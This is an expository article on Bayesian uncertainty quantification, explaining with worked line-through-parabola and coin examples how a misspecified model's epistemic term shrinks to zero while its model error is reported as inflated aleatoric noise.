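# How a misspecified Bayesian model reports its own error as noise

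## How predictive uncertainty is split into two parts

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how wrong a prediction may be. Its methods return a probability distribution over the possible outcomes instead of a single number or label, and many of them split the spread of that distribution into two parts. The aleatoric part represents chance in the outcome itself, and the epistemic part represents what the forecaster does not yet know but could learn.

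Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain on one day is 50%, while her best estimate of 20% for another day may rest on very little data. More data would make the 20% estimate more reliable but would leave the 50% chance unchanged. The difference between these two kinds of uncertainty matters in practice when someone can postpone a decision, hand it to a human, or collect more observations.

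The split remains standard. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review dozens of methods that compute the split or supply its inputs. They warn, however, that it is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the entropy formula given below.

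### From data to a forecast

Regression means predicting a number y from inputs x. Suppose that x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the true outcome is y = x² plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation 0.1, so variance 0.01. An analyst who knows none of this decides to fit a straight line:

y = a + bx + Gaussian noise with variance s²

The parameter θ consists of the unknown numbers a, b and s². Each value of θ determines a distribution p(y | x, θ) for every x. The model is the set of all these distributions.

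A Bayesian analyst does not pick one θ. She starts from a prior, p(θ), which spreads probability over the parameter values before any data arrive. The likelihood of a value θ is the probability (for a continuous outcome, the density) that θ assigns to the outcomes she then observes. For n independent observations, Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

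Here D is the data and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the posterior. If one line makes the observed points twice as likely as another line does, its weight relative to that line doubles.

To forecast y at a new x, she averages the distributions in the model, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

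This average is the posterior predictive distribution. The integral can rarely be solved for a model as large as a neural network, so practitioners draw a handful of parameter values from an approximate posterior and average the resulting forecasts. Ensembling is similar but doesn't use Bayes' rule. The practitioner trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the forecasts with equal weights. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number of networks at five to ten, because training each one takes so much computation. Both methods produce a weighted collection of forecasts, which is the only input to the formulas for splitting uncertainty.

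Averaging forecasts loses information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with a coin. If every possible bias is equally probable, the averaged forecast for heads is 1/2. If the coin is certainly fair, the averaged forecast is also 1/2. Total ignorance of the bias and exact knowledge of it lead to the same prediction, and only the distribution over possible biases distinguishes them.

### Two formulas for the two parts

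Authors disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover. From here on, aleatoric uncertainty means the spread in y that remains for someone who knows the true distribution of y given the chosen inputs x. In the example, it is a variance of 0.01 at every x. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what that true distribution is. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) define the pair in nearly the same way in *Position*. The phrase "given the chosen inputs" matters because Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a case in which two classes overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate cleanly once it sees a second. The overlap counts as aleatoric uncertainty when only the first feature is used, although it comes from not having the second.

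The quantities just defined are facts about the world and about somebody's knowledge of it. A method returns two numbers, the aleatoric term and the epistemic term, which may or may not equal those quantities.

The commoner way of computing them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. For a continuous outcome, an integral replaces the sum. The result, called differential entropy, can be negative, but the epistemic term below cannot.

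Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived an entropy split and a variance split for the same Bayesian neural networks. The entropy version is:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged forecast. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual forecasts. It serves as the aleatoric term because it measures the uncertainty about y that would remain, on average, if θ were known. Mutual information, the epistemic term, is total entropy minus expected entropy. It measures how much observing y would reduce uncertainty about θ on average, and it is zero when all the individual forecasts agree.

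The variance version rests on a textbook identity, the law of total variance:

total variance = expected variance + variance of the means

Each forecast has a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric term, and the variance of the means is the epistemic term. Suppose that, after a few observations, two lines are equally probable. Their heights at x = 0.5 are 0.2 and 0.4, and each has noise variance 0.04. Then the aleatoric term is 0.04 and the epistemic term is 0.01 (own calculation).

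Coins show the same thing with less machinery. Take two equally weighted coin models, one giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Compare them with two models that both give 0.5. The averaged forecast is 0.5 for either pair. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the formulas yield the following (own calculation):

| Quantity | Models at 0.9 and 0.1 | Both models at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
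| Expected entropy (aleatoric term) | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information (epistemic term) | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected variance (aleatoric term) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic term) | 0.16 | 0 |

The totals match, but the splits differ. All of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric when the models agree, while over half counts as epistemic when they disagree, and in that case a few tosses would indeed reveal which of them is closer to the real coin.

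For coins, the two formulas give similar results. They can differ when the outcome has more than two possible values, because variance measures only how much the models' means disagree. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer entropy when distributions have several peaks. For example, suppose one of two equally weighted models predicts y = 0 with certainty and the other predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both means are zero, so the variance of the means is zero, but the mutual information is one bit (own calculation).

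The split is useful when the model suits the problem. Depeweg and colleagues tested it on active learning, in which a program chooses the inputs whose outcomes it will observe next. On three toy problems, they compared choosing by mutual information with choosing by total entropy, and measured the average log-likelihood on fresh data (higher is better) after 150 rounds. Mutual information scored higher where the noise level varied with x (−1.79 against −1.92) and on a simulated two-dimensional system with awkward dynamics (1.18 against 0.57). The two methods scored nearly the same on a problem with two-peaked noise (−2.04 and −2.06). Total entropy leads the program to choose noisy inputs, where it learns little from further data.

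### Comparing a forecast with the truth

Unlike the quantities introduced so far, the log score measures how good a forecast is. It is the score that corresponds to entropy, and it equals minus the logarithm of the probability, or density, that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.5 for heads scores 1 bit when heads comes up, and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.152 bits. The log score is also minus the log-likelihood of a single observation, so a parameter with a high likelihood has a low total log score on the data.

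Write p for the true distribution and q for the forecast. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the extra log score that a forecaster pays, on average, for using q when the outcomes come from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The expected log score then separates exactly:

expected log score of q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

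If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the forecast is 0.5, the expected score is 1 bit, of which 0.469 bits come from the coin's randomness and 0.531 bits from avoidable error (own calculation). Expected squared error also splits into two parts, the true variance and the squared distance between the predicted mean and the true mean.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) use this connection to explain where entropy and variance come from. A forecaster who fully trusts a distribution q can calculate the expected loss of the best possible forecast. This expected loss is the entropy of q under the log score and the variance of q under squared error. Both calculations assume that q is right, so the actual losses may be quite different if q is wrong.

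Wimmer and colleagues explain that mutual information is the average KL divergence from each single forecast to the averaged forecast. When the coin models forecast 0.9 and 0.1, each is 0.531 bits from the average of 0.5, which gives the figure in the table. This calculation compares the forecasts only with their average and does not include the true distribution p.

### When no parameter is right

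A model is misspecified if the true distribution is not among the distributions it contains. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) gives a regression example in which the analyst assumes Gaussian noise but the real noise has heavy tails, meaning frequent large deviations. More data cannot fix this, because a Gaussian never has heavy tails. The paper also describes a car approaching a fork in the road. The sensible predictions are "left" and "right", but a single Gaussian has to put its centre between them, where there is no lane. In the running example, the mean is misspecified, because no choice of a, b and s² turns a line into a parabola.

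Experiments by Depeweg and colleagues give some indication of how much this worsens predictions. On the problem with two-peaked noise, they also ran a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method, with Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood was −2.86, against −2.04 for the network that could represent two peaks. The comparison is not clean, since the Gaussian process also selected its own training points, but the gap is large.

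Model error is the gap between the true distribution and the one the fitted model settles on. Jiménez and colleagues separate its two sources by comparing expected losses. One is approximation error, the expected loss of the best distribution in the model minus that of the true distribution, which remains even if an analyst finds the best parameter. For example, the best line through the parabola by squared error is flat, at height 1/3. It is too high in the middle and too low at both ends, and its squared distance from the parabola averages 0.089, about nine times the true noise variance (own calculation).

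Estimation bias is what training adds on top, when it misses the best parameter in the same direction time after time. Suppose the analyst switches to the model y = cx² plus noise, which contains the truth at c = 1, but penalises large coefficients so heavily that repeated fits centre on c = 0.8. The approximation error is now zero. The forecast at x = 1 is still 0.2 too low. (A trap for readers of the literature: the "approximation uncertainty" of Hüllermeier and Waegeman is neither of these. It is the uncertainty about how close the fitted predictor comes to the best one in the model.)

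Researchers disagree about how much approximation error matters for modern networks. Jiménez and colleagues argue that it vanishes for networks that can represent almost any function, leaving estimation bias as the serious problem. Kato and colleagues are less confident. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it, and it may need an impractical number of units. A network with a very flexible mean can also still have a rigid assumption about the shape of the noise.

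Neither formula accounts for model error, whatever its source. Expected entropy, mutual information, expected variance and the variance of the means are all averages over forecasts inside the model, and none of them includes the true distribution of y. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, accordingly say that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and likelihood are well specified. Wimmer and colleagues similarly find the relation between expected entropy and the true aleatoric uncertainty "by no means clear".

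If the real coin lands heads nine times in ten, the two coin models at 0.5 give an aleatoric term of 1 bit, although the real aleatoric uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The epistemic term is zero, even though the models put the probability of heads at 0.5 instead of 0.9. A thousand more tosses would change neither term, because both models assign the same likelihood to any given sequence, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at one half each.

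That model is oversimplified because it has no parameter to learn. A real model has many, and its epistemic term starts out positive and shrinks towards zero as the posterior concentrates around one value. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026) derives this limit for the variance formula. The claim examined here is that the epistemic term vanishes even when every parameter value is wrong, while the model error remains. That error is then either counted as noise in the aleatoric term or missing from both terms.

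## Why the posterior becomes certain when every parameter is wrong

The two coin models give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.1, so both are wrong if the real coin lands heads six times in ten. An analyst who starts with equal weights multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 model by nine after each head and divides them by nine after each tail. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 9²⁰ to one, or about 10¹⁹ to one (own calculation). The mutual information between the model and the next toss has fallen from 0.531 bits to practically zero. The forecast for heads is 0.9 although the real chance is 0.6, and further tosses will almost certainly make the posterior even more certain.

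Models with continuous parameters behave in the same way. The reason is easier to see in a different form of Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule as a minimisation problem

Let Q be any probability distribution over the parameter θ, and give it a cost:

cost(Q) = average over Q of [−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n

The first term is the average log score on the data for parameter values drawn from Q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The posterior is the Q with the lowest cost. To check this, write the posterior as prior times likelihood divided by a normalising total Z, and put it into the definition of the KL divergence:

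KL(Q‖posterior) = KL(Q‖prior) − average over Q of [Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + log Z

The right-hand side equals n × cost(Q) + log Z. Since log Z does not depend on Q, the same Q minimises both the cost and the divergence from Q to the posterior. The divergence is lowest when Q is the posterior, so the posterior also minimises the cost.

This form makes sense even if the model is wrong, so *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) treats it as an alternative justification for Bayes' rule, under which the posterior remains a reasonable answer for anyone who accepts this objective function as the right way to judge beliefs about θ. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif et al., 2025) uses the same function to explain what happens with a lot of data.

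The objective includes KL(Q‖prior) divided by n, so for any fixed Q with a finite divergence from the prior, this penalty goes to zero as n grows. A narrower Q has a larger divergence, and a single point has an infinite one if the prior is continuous, so the posterior keeps some width at every finite n. But shrinking Q in proportion to 1/√n in each of d directions adds only about (d/2) log n to the divergence, and that amount divided by n still goes to zero (own calculation).

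Meanwhile, the average log score on the data approaches the expected log score under the true distribution, L(θ). The cost that remains is therefore

average over Q of L(θ) = H(p) + average over Q of KL(p‖p_θ)

Here p_θ is the distribution that θ determines, and in regression both terms on the right are also averaged over the inputs. The expression is linear in Q. If Q puts 60% of its weight on one parameter and 40% on another, the expression equals the 60/40 weighted average of its values at those two parameters. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so a point mass at the KL-closest parameter, called θ* from here on, minimizes the expression. This holds whether or not KL(p‖p_θ*) is zero.

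For the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, the expected log score (lower is better) is 1.420 bits for the 0.9 model and 2.054 bits for the 0.1 model. Splitting the weight 62.5% to 37.5% gives an averaged forecast of 0.6, which has the best possible expected score, 0.971 bits. But Bayes' rule evaluates that split by the average of the two models' scores, 1.658 bits, so it favours putting all the weight on the 0.9 model (own calculation). *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) attributes the poor predictions of misspecified Bayesian models to this gap between the average score and the score of the averaged forecast. The first is an upper bound on the second, and putting all the weight on the best single distribution minimises both only when no average of the model's distributions scores better.

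Approximating the posterior with variational inference, a common method, does not prevent the collapse. This method picks the member of a convenient family, often the Gaussians, that is closest to the posterior. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this approximation also becomes Gaussian around the KL-closest value.

### The theorems and their conditions

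The derivation so far is only a sketch, because it takes the limit of the objective before minimising it, and reversing those steps can change the result. Statisticians have supplied the missing conditions since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates in a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the true distribution and where the prior puts its weight, and it may contain more than one point. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. Exponential families, which include the Gaussian and binomial distributions, show this convergence under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. The posterior again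 concentrates near the KL-closest points, at a rate that depends on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near those points.

For a fixed, finite number of parameters, there is a more precise result. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior from n independent observations approaches a Gaussian. Its centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest likelihood, and this estimate itself converges to θ*. Its covariance is H⁻¹/n, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L(θ) at θ*, also called the expected Hessian of the log loss. H measures how steeply the expected log score worsens as θ moves away from θ*. The theorem requires that:

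- exactly one parameter value minimises the KL divergence, and the minimum is finite;
- the log-likelihood is smooth enough near θ*, and H is positive definite, so that L(θ) rises in every direction;
- the prior density is continuous and positive around θ*;
- statistical tests exist that can separate θ* from all parameters beyond any fixed distance, with error probabilities that go to zero.

The paper shows that the tests required by the last condition exist if the parameter set is closed and bounded, θ* is unique and the densities vary continuously with θ. It expresses doubt that any equally simple condition is enough for unbounded sets. None of the conditions requires the model to be correct.

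The running example satisfies the smoothness conditions. The arithmetic is simpler if the analyst already knows that the noise variance is 0.01 and has to estimate only the intercept a and the slope b. The KL-closest line is flat, at height 1/3. For a large number of observations n, the posterior variances are approximately 0.01/n for a and 0.03/n for b, with no correlation between them. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x = 1 is therefore 0.2/√n, which is 0.02 after 100 observations. The true mean there is 1, so the KL-closest line is too low by 0.667, or 33 posterior standard deviations. After 10,000 observations, the same error is 333 posterior standard deviations (own calculation).

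McLatchie and colleagues contrast this with how scientists react when a theory fails. They note that the Standard Model of particle physics does not correctly predict the muon's magnetic moment. More measurements of the same discrepancy would not make physicists more confident in the theory's best-fitting parameters, but a posterior computed within the theory would still narrow around them.

### The sandwich covariance

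The width H⁻¹/n is usually wrong even as a statement about θ*. Imagine that the analyst repeats the whole data collection many times and computes the maximum-likelihood estimate each time. For large n, these estimates have covariance

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

where J is the covariance of the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood at θ*. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. (The introduction to the 2012 paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart prints the inverse of this matrix. The correct form follows its Lemma 2.2.)

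J measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next, while H measures only the curvature of the expected score. J equals H when the model is right, and the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹. They generally differ when the model is wrong, but the width of the posterior still depends only on H.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the difference with a model that assumes Gaussian data of variance 1 and estimates only the mean. If the true standard deviation is σ, a 95% posterior interval has half-width 1.96/√n, but covering the true mean in 95% of samples would require 1.96σ/√n. The interval contains the true mean in only about 49% of samples when σ = 3, and in almost all samples when σ = 1/3 (own calculation).

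For the straight line, the sandwich variances are 0.099/n for a and 0.449/n for b, which are 9.9 and 15 times the posterior variances (own calculation). Jewson reviews two ways to correct such differences. One adjusts the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the other replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic expression built from its gradient. Both give the posterior the sandwich covariance. A single learning rate generally cannot correct the variance of every parameter, because for the line it would have to multiply the variance of a by 9.9 and that of b by 15.

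These corrections better represent the uncertainty about θ*, but they do very little about model error. With the sandwich covariance, the standard deviation of the line's height at x = 1 is 0.74/√n instead of 0.2/√n. At 10,000 observations, that is 0.0074 instead of 0.002, against an error of 0.667 (own calculation). The corrected posterior is 3.7 times as wide, but it narrows at the same rate around the best line, which still has that error.

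### How fast the mutual information vanishes

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives the mutual information at an input x from the posterior over θ. It equals the entropy of the current posterior minus the expected entropy of the posterior after observing y at x. The expectation is over outcomes drawn from the model's posterior predictive distribution, not from the process that generates the real data.

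When the posterior is approximately Gaussian, this becomes a formula. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. The inverse covariance is nH after n observations, and one more at x adds the Fisher information F(x). This is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at x, and here too the expectation is over outcomes drawn from the fitted model. The drop in entropy is therefore

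mutual information at x ≈ ½ log det(I + F(x)H⁻¹/n) ≈ tr(F(x)H⁻¹) / (2n)

I is the identity matrix, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.443 bits. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) gives both kinds of Gaussian approximation, one with the determinant and one with the trace. Strictly, the last step from the theorem to this formula needs more regularity than the theorem assumes, because two distributions can be close in total variation and still differ in entropy.

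Neither F(x) nor H grows with n, so as long as H is positive definite, the epistemic term shrinks like 1/n whether or not the model is right.

For the line with known noise variance s², the matrices are simple. F(x) has entries 1, x, x and x², all divided by s². H is the average of F(x) over the inputs, so it has 1 and 1/3 on the diagonal, also divided by s², and zeros elsewhere. The noise variance cancels:

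mutual information at x ≈ (1 + 3x²) / (2n)

The outcomes y do not appear in this expression. In a Gaussian linear model with known noise, this holds even without approximation, because the posterior covariance depends only on the inputs, the noise variance and the prior. Once the analyst has chosen the inputs, she can compute the epistemic term for every x before seeing any outcomes. She would get the same values if the true curve were a sine wave or a staircase instead of a parabola, so misfit cannot raise the epistemic term.

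The following values are for x = 1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a prior too wide to matter (own calculation):

| Observations | Mutual information (nats) | Posterior standard deviation of the line's height | Same, with the sandwich covariance | Error of the KL-closest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.023 | 0.667 |
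| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 | 0.0074 | 0.667 |

If the analyst widens the posterior to the sandwich covariance, the misfit does affect the mutual information, because J contains the residuals. At x = 1 and for large n, the mutual information rises from 2/n to about 27/n nats, but it still goes to zero at the same rate. Estimating the noise variance instead of fixing it adds only 1/(2n) nats at every x, and the size of the misfit cancels again (own calculation), because the fitted noise variance includes the misfit.

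In logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the observed labels. H is again the average of F(x), so the mutual information averaged over the inputs is about d/(2n) for d parameters, however badly the model fits (own calculation). In a model whose mean is a curved function of θ, H also contains the residuals multiplied by that curvature. Misfit can then raise or lower the constant, and might raise it a great deal if H is close to singular, but an analyst cannot infer the size of the model error from such a change.

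In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), David MacKay proposed measures of this kind for choosing which data to collect. He warned in the abstract that they all assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

The loss of uncertainty also affects decision rules built on the posterior. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) uses the posterior to construct a set of plausible distributions and judges a portfolio by its worst case over that set. The paper shows that if the posterior concentrates and the distributions vary continuously with the parameter, the set contracts and the evaluation approaches what it would be if the distribution were known. Under a misspecified model, a cautious investor therefore acts as if one wrong distribution were certain. The paper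 handles misspecification with a separate adjustment based on KL divergence.

### Where the premise fails

Several parameters may be equally close to the truth. If the real coin is fair, the 0.9 and 0.1 models are equally bad, and the posterior odds of 0.9 over 0.1 are 9 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference wanders without settling. Berk's 1966 paper gives an example in which the posterior likewise never converges to a fixed distribution over the equally good points. Yet at almost any moment the posterior is nearly certain of one model. *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020), a blog post, calls this "Berk's paradox" and compares the choice of the winner to a fair coin flip. The mutual information returns to 0.531 bits only when the numbers of heads and tails are equal. The chance of a tie is 8% after 100 tosses and 0.8% after 10,000 (own calculation).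 The posterior therefore doesn't converge to one point, but the epistemic term still gives almost no indication of the error.

Neural networks violate the uniqueness condition because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameter but not the function. In many networks, the weights can also move in some directions without changing the output, which makes H singular, so the Gaussian limit does not apply. Kleijn and van der Vaart have a weaker result for this case. Given suitable tests and enough prior weight near the set of KL-closest parameters, the posterior concentrates around that whole set. If all the parameters in the set give the same forecast at x, the mutual information there is zero, even when the posterior is spread over millions of them.

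The KL-closest parameters might, however, agree on the training inputs and disagree elsewhere. Consider the model y = bx + c|x| plus noise, with every observation taken at positive x. The data determine only b + c, while the forecast at x = −1 depends on c − b. With independent standard Gaussian priors on b and c and a noise variance of 0.01, the mutual information at x = −1 stays at 2.65 nats for any number of observations at positive x (own calculation). This is an exception to the 1/n rate, and it explains why an epistemic term can be large on unfamiliar inputs. But the mutual information stays high because there are no data at negative x, and it would be just as large if the model were correct.

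The 1/n rate also assumes a model of fixed size. An analyst who adds polynomial terms as data arrive will eventually include x², which eliminates the model error in the running example. Adding terms can also stop the epistemic term from shrinking, even if the new terms don't reduce the error. If a Gaussian linear model with known noise gains one parameter for every ten observations, the average mutual information stays near 0.05 nats (own calculation) and still depends only on the inputs. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so the limit for a fixed number of parameters may not describe their behavior well at realistic sample sizes. Even a fixed model can need many observations before its posterior concentrates, as in the regression problem that motivated the SafeBayes method.

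Another assumption is that the data come from a fixed source. The KL-closest line depends on which inputs are sampled. Over inputs from −1 to 1 it is flat, but over inputs from 0 to 1 it has slope 1 and intercept −1/6 (own calculation). In active learning, the current posterior helps determine the next input, so the choice of data and the KL-closest parameter can keep changing each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) review this problem for economic agents who learn from the results of their own actions. They study Berk–Nash equilibria, in which the agents' actions are optimal given their beliefs and the beliefs fit the resulting data as closely as the wrong model allows. Such agents can still become certain about a wrong model, but the theorems for independent data no longer guarantee it.

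The exception most relevant to model error changes the prior. Standard Bayesian inference gives zero prior probability to every distribution outside the model. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, drop this assumption for a class of linear problems in economics. Their unknown θ is defined independently of the model, such as the average effect of a treatment. The model imposes more equations on θ than θ has components, and the prior allows the true θ to violate them. In one of their examples, an analyst knows the exact probability of a "yes" at several inputs and wants to know it at two unobserved inputs, but no logistic curve passes through all the known values.

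There is no sampling error if the analyst knows the distribution of the observable data perfectly, as if n were infinite. Even then, the posterior for θ concentrates on the pseudo-true value, the one that violates the equations least, only under special sequences of priors, and seemingly small changes to those priors destroy the concentration. An analyst who uses these priors believes, before seeing the data, that misspecification is negligible. Even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong, the analyst must still believe that the violation is as small as the data permit.

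Andrews and colleagues instead propose intervals centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width proportional to the square root of the smallest achievable violation. The interval is wider when the model fits worse, and it does not shrink to a point as data accumulate. The intervals have correct average coverage under every prior in the class, however severe the misspecification. The class is restrictive because its priors treat violations of the same size as equally likely in every direction, after a suitable weighting of the equations. An analyst who has reason to expect errors in a particular direction would need a different prior, and she could not use the data to choose it.

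## How the fitted noise absorbs the model's error

Most of the straight-line calculations so far assumed that the analyst knew the noise variance, s². She usually doesn't, so she estimates it along with the intercept and slope. The posterior concentrates on one value of s², just as it concentrates on one line. That value is the aleatoric term, and in the running example it is almost ten times too large.

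### One noise variance for every input

Write f(x) for the true mean of y at x, σ²(x) for the true noise variance there, and m(x) for the mean that the model predicts. Under Gaussian noise with variance s², the expected log score is

L = ½ log(2πs²) + R/(2s²)

Here R is the expected squared prediction error, the average of (y − m(x))² over inputs and outcomes. Whatever the value of s², the line with the lowest R also has the lowest L, so the KL-closest line is the best line by squared error. The derivative of L with respect to s² is 1/(2s²) − R/(2s⁴), which is zero only at

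s² = R

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives this result for linear models. It calls the KL-closest distribution "reliable" because the distribution's variance equals its average squared error, even if its line is not the true mean.

R has two parts. The prediction error y − m(x) is the sum of the noise, y − f(x), and the misfit, f(x) − m(x). Since the noise averages zero at every x, the cross term disappears when one squares the sum and takes the average:

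R = average of σ²(x) + average of (f(x) − m(x))²

So the KL-closest noise variance equals the true noise variance plus the mean squared misfit. The derivation doesn't require the true noise to be Gaussian, and it works for curves and neural networks as well as for lines.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, use the same split for linear regression and call the second part "nonlinearity". They point out that an analyst who ignores misspecification treats nonlinearity as interchangeable noise. The mistake is easy to see in the residual bootstrap, which simulates new data by adding randomly drawn residuals to the model's predictions. With a flat line fitted to the parabola, residuals are about +0.67 near x = 1 and −0.33 near x = 0. The bootstrap is as likely to add +0.67 at x = 0 as at x = 1, so it can produce an outcome of 1 at x = 0, where real outcomes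 stay close to 0 (own calculation).

The posterior for s² concentrates around the same value. With the usual priors, for which Grünwald and van Ommen give exact formulas, the posterior mean of s² approaches the average squared residual as data accumulate. In a model of fixed size, that average converges to R. The posterior standard deviation of s² is about s²√(2/n), so the analyst also becomes more certain of the inflated value as n grows.

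### The straight line through the parabola

The best line through the parabola is flat at height 1/3, the average of x². Since x⁴ averages 1/5,

mean squared misfit = 1/5 − (1/3)² = 4/45 ≈ 0.0889

and the fitted noise variance is 0.01 + 0.0889 = 0.0989. About 90% of the reported noise is misfit. After 10,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation of s² is 0.0014, and the true noise variance lies 64 of these standard deviations below the posterior mean (own calculation).

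The epistemic term in the variance formula is the posterior variance of the line's height, s²(1 + 3x²)/n, which averages 2s²/n over the inputs. Misfit does affect this number, because the inflated s² makes it 9.9 times as large as it would be with the noise variance known to be 0.01. It still shrinks like 1/n. The table gives large-sample approximations, averaged over the inputs (own calculation):

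| Quantity | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| True noise variance | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Aleatoric term | 0.0989 | 0.0989 |
| Squared distance between the fitted line and the true mean | 0.0914 | 0.0889 |
| Epistemic term | 0.0020 | 0.000020 |
| Actual squared prediction error | 0.1014 | 0.0989 |
| Reported total variance | 0.1009 | 0.0989 |

The totals are nearly right at both sample sizes, but the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty is badly wrong. At 10,000 observations, the fitted line's average squared distance from the truth is about 4,500 times the epistemic term. An analyst who takes the terms literally would conclude that there is almost nothing left to learn, although adding an x² term would remove nine tenths of the squared error.

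The total is right only on average over the inputs. For large n, the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.283 to 0.950 at every x. It contains about 96% of all outcomes, so an overall coverage check would not reveal the problem. Coverage is 99.8% at x = 0 but falls to 31% at x = 1, where the true mean is 1, above the top of the interval. Nearly all the misses occur where x is beyond ±0.85, and the missed outcomes there all lie above the interval (own calculation).

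The fitted noise also changes with the choice of inputs, whereas real measurement noise of constant variance would not. If the analyst samples only between −0.5 and 0.5, where the parabola is flatter, the mean squared misfit falls to 0.0056 and the fitted noise variance to 0.0156 (own calculation). Buja and colleagues illustrate the general point with a picture of a curve that a straight line fits almost perfectly over a narrow range of inputs and badly over a wide one. They also consider outcomes with no noise at all. If y were exactly x², the analyst would still report a noise variance of 0.0889.

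### The same result in entropy

The entropy formula gives the same result in a neater form. A Gaussian with variance s² has entropy ½ log(2πe s²), with e the base of natural logarithms. Putting s² = R into the expected log score gives ½ log(2πeR), which is exactly the entropy of the fitted Gaussian. Since the expected log score always equals H(p) + KL(p‖q), it follows that, in the limit of many observations,

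aleatoric term = true entropy + KL divergence from the truth to the fitted model

with every quantity averaged over the inputs. For the line, the true entropy is −0.884 nats, the divergence is 1.146 nats, and the aleatoric term is 0.262 nats (own calculation). The aleatoric term contains all of the model error, as measured by the log score.

The fit inflates the noise because doing so improves the log score. If s² stays at its true value of 0.01, the divergence is the mean squared misfit divided by 2s², or 4.44 nats per observation. Raising s² to 0.0989 reduces the divergence to 1.15 nats, the lowest value possible for Gaussian forecasts centred on the wrong line with one common variance.

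### Measured overestimates

In *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the inflation of the fitted noise in neural networks. They drew 1,000 observations from the curve x(1 + sin x), with x between 1 and 9, and added noise of known variance. They trained either a Bayesian network or an ensemble of five networks to predict the mean, then fitted a single noise variance to the remaining errors. With the Bayesian network, the fitted variance was 2.41 when the true variance was 0.5, 3.20 when it was 1, 4.02 when it was 2, and 10.35 when it was 8.

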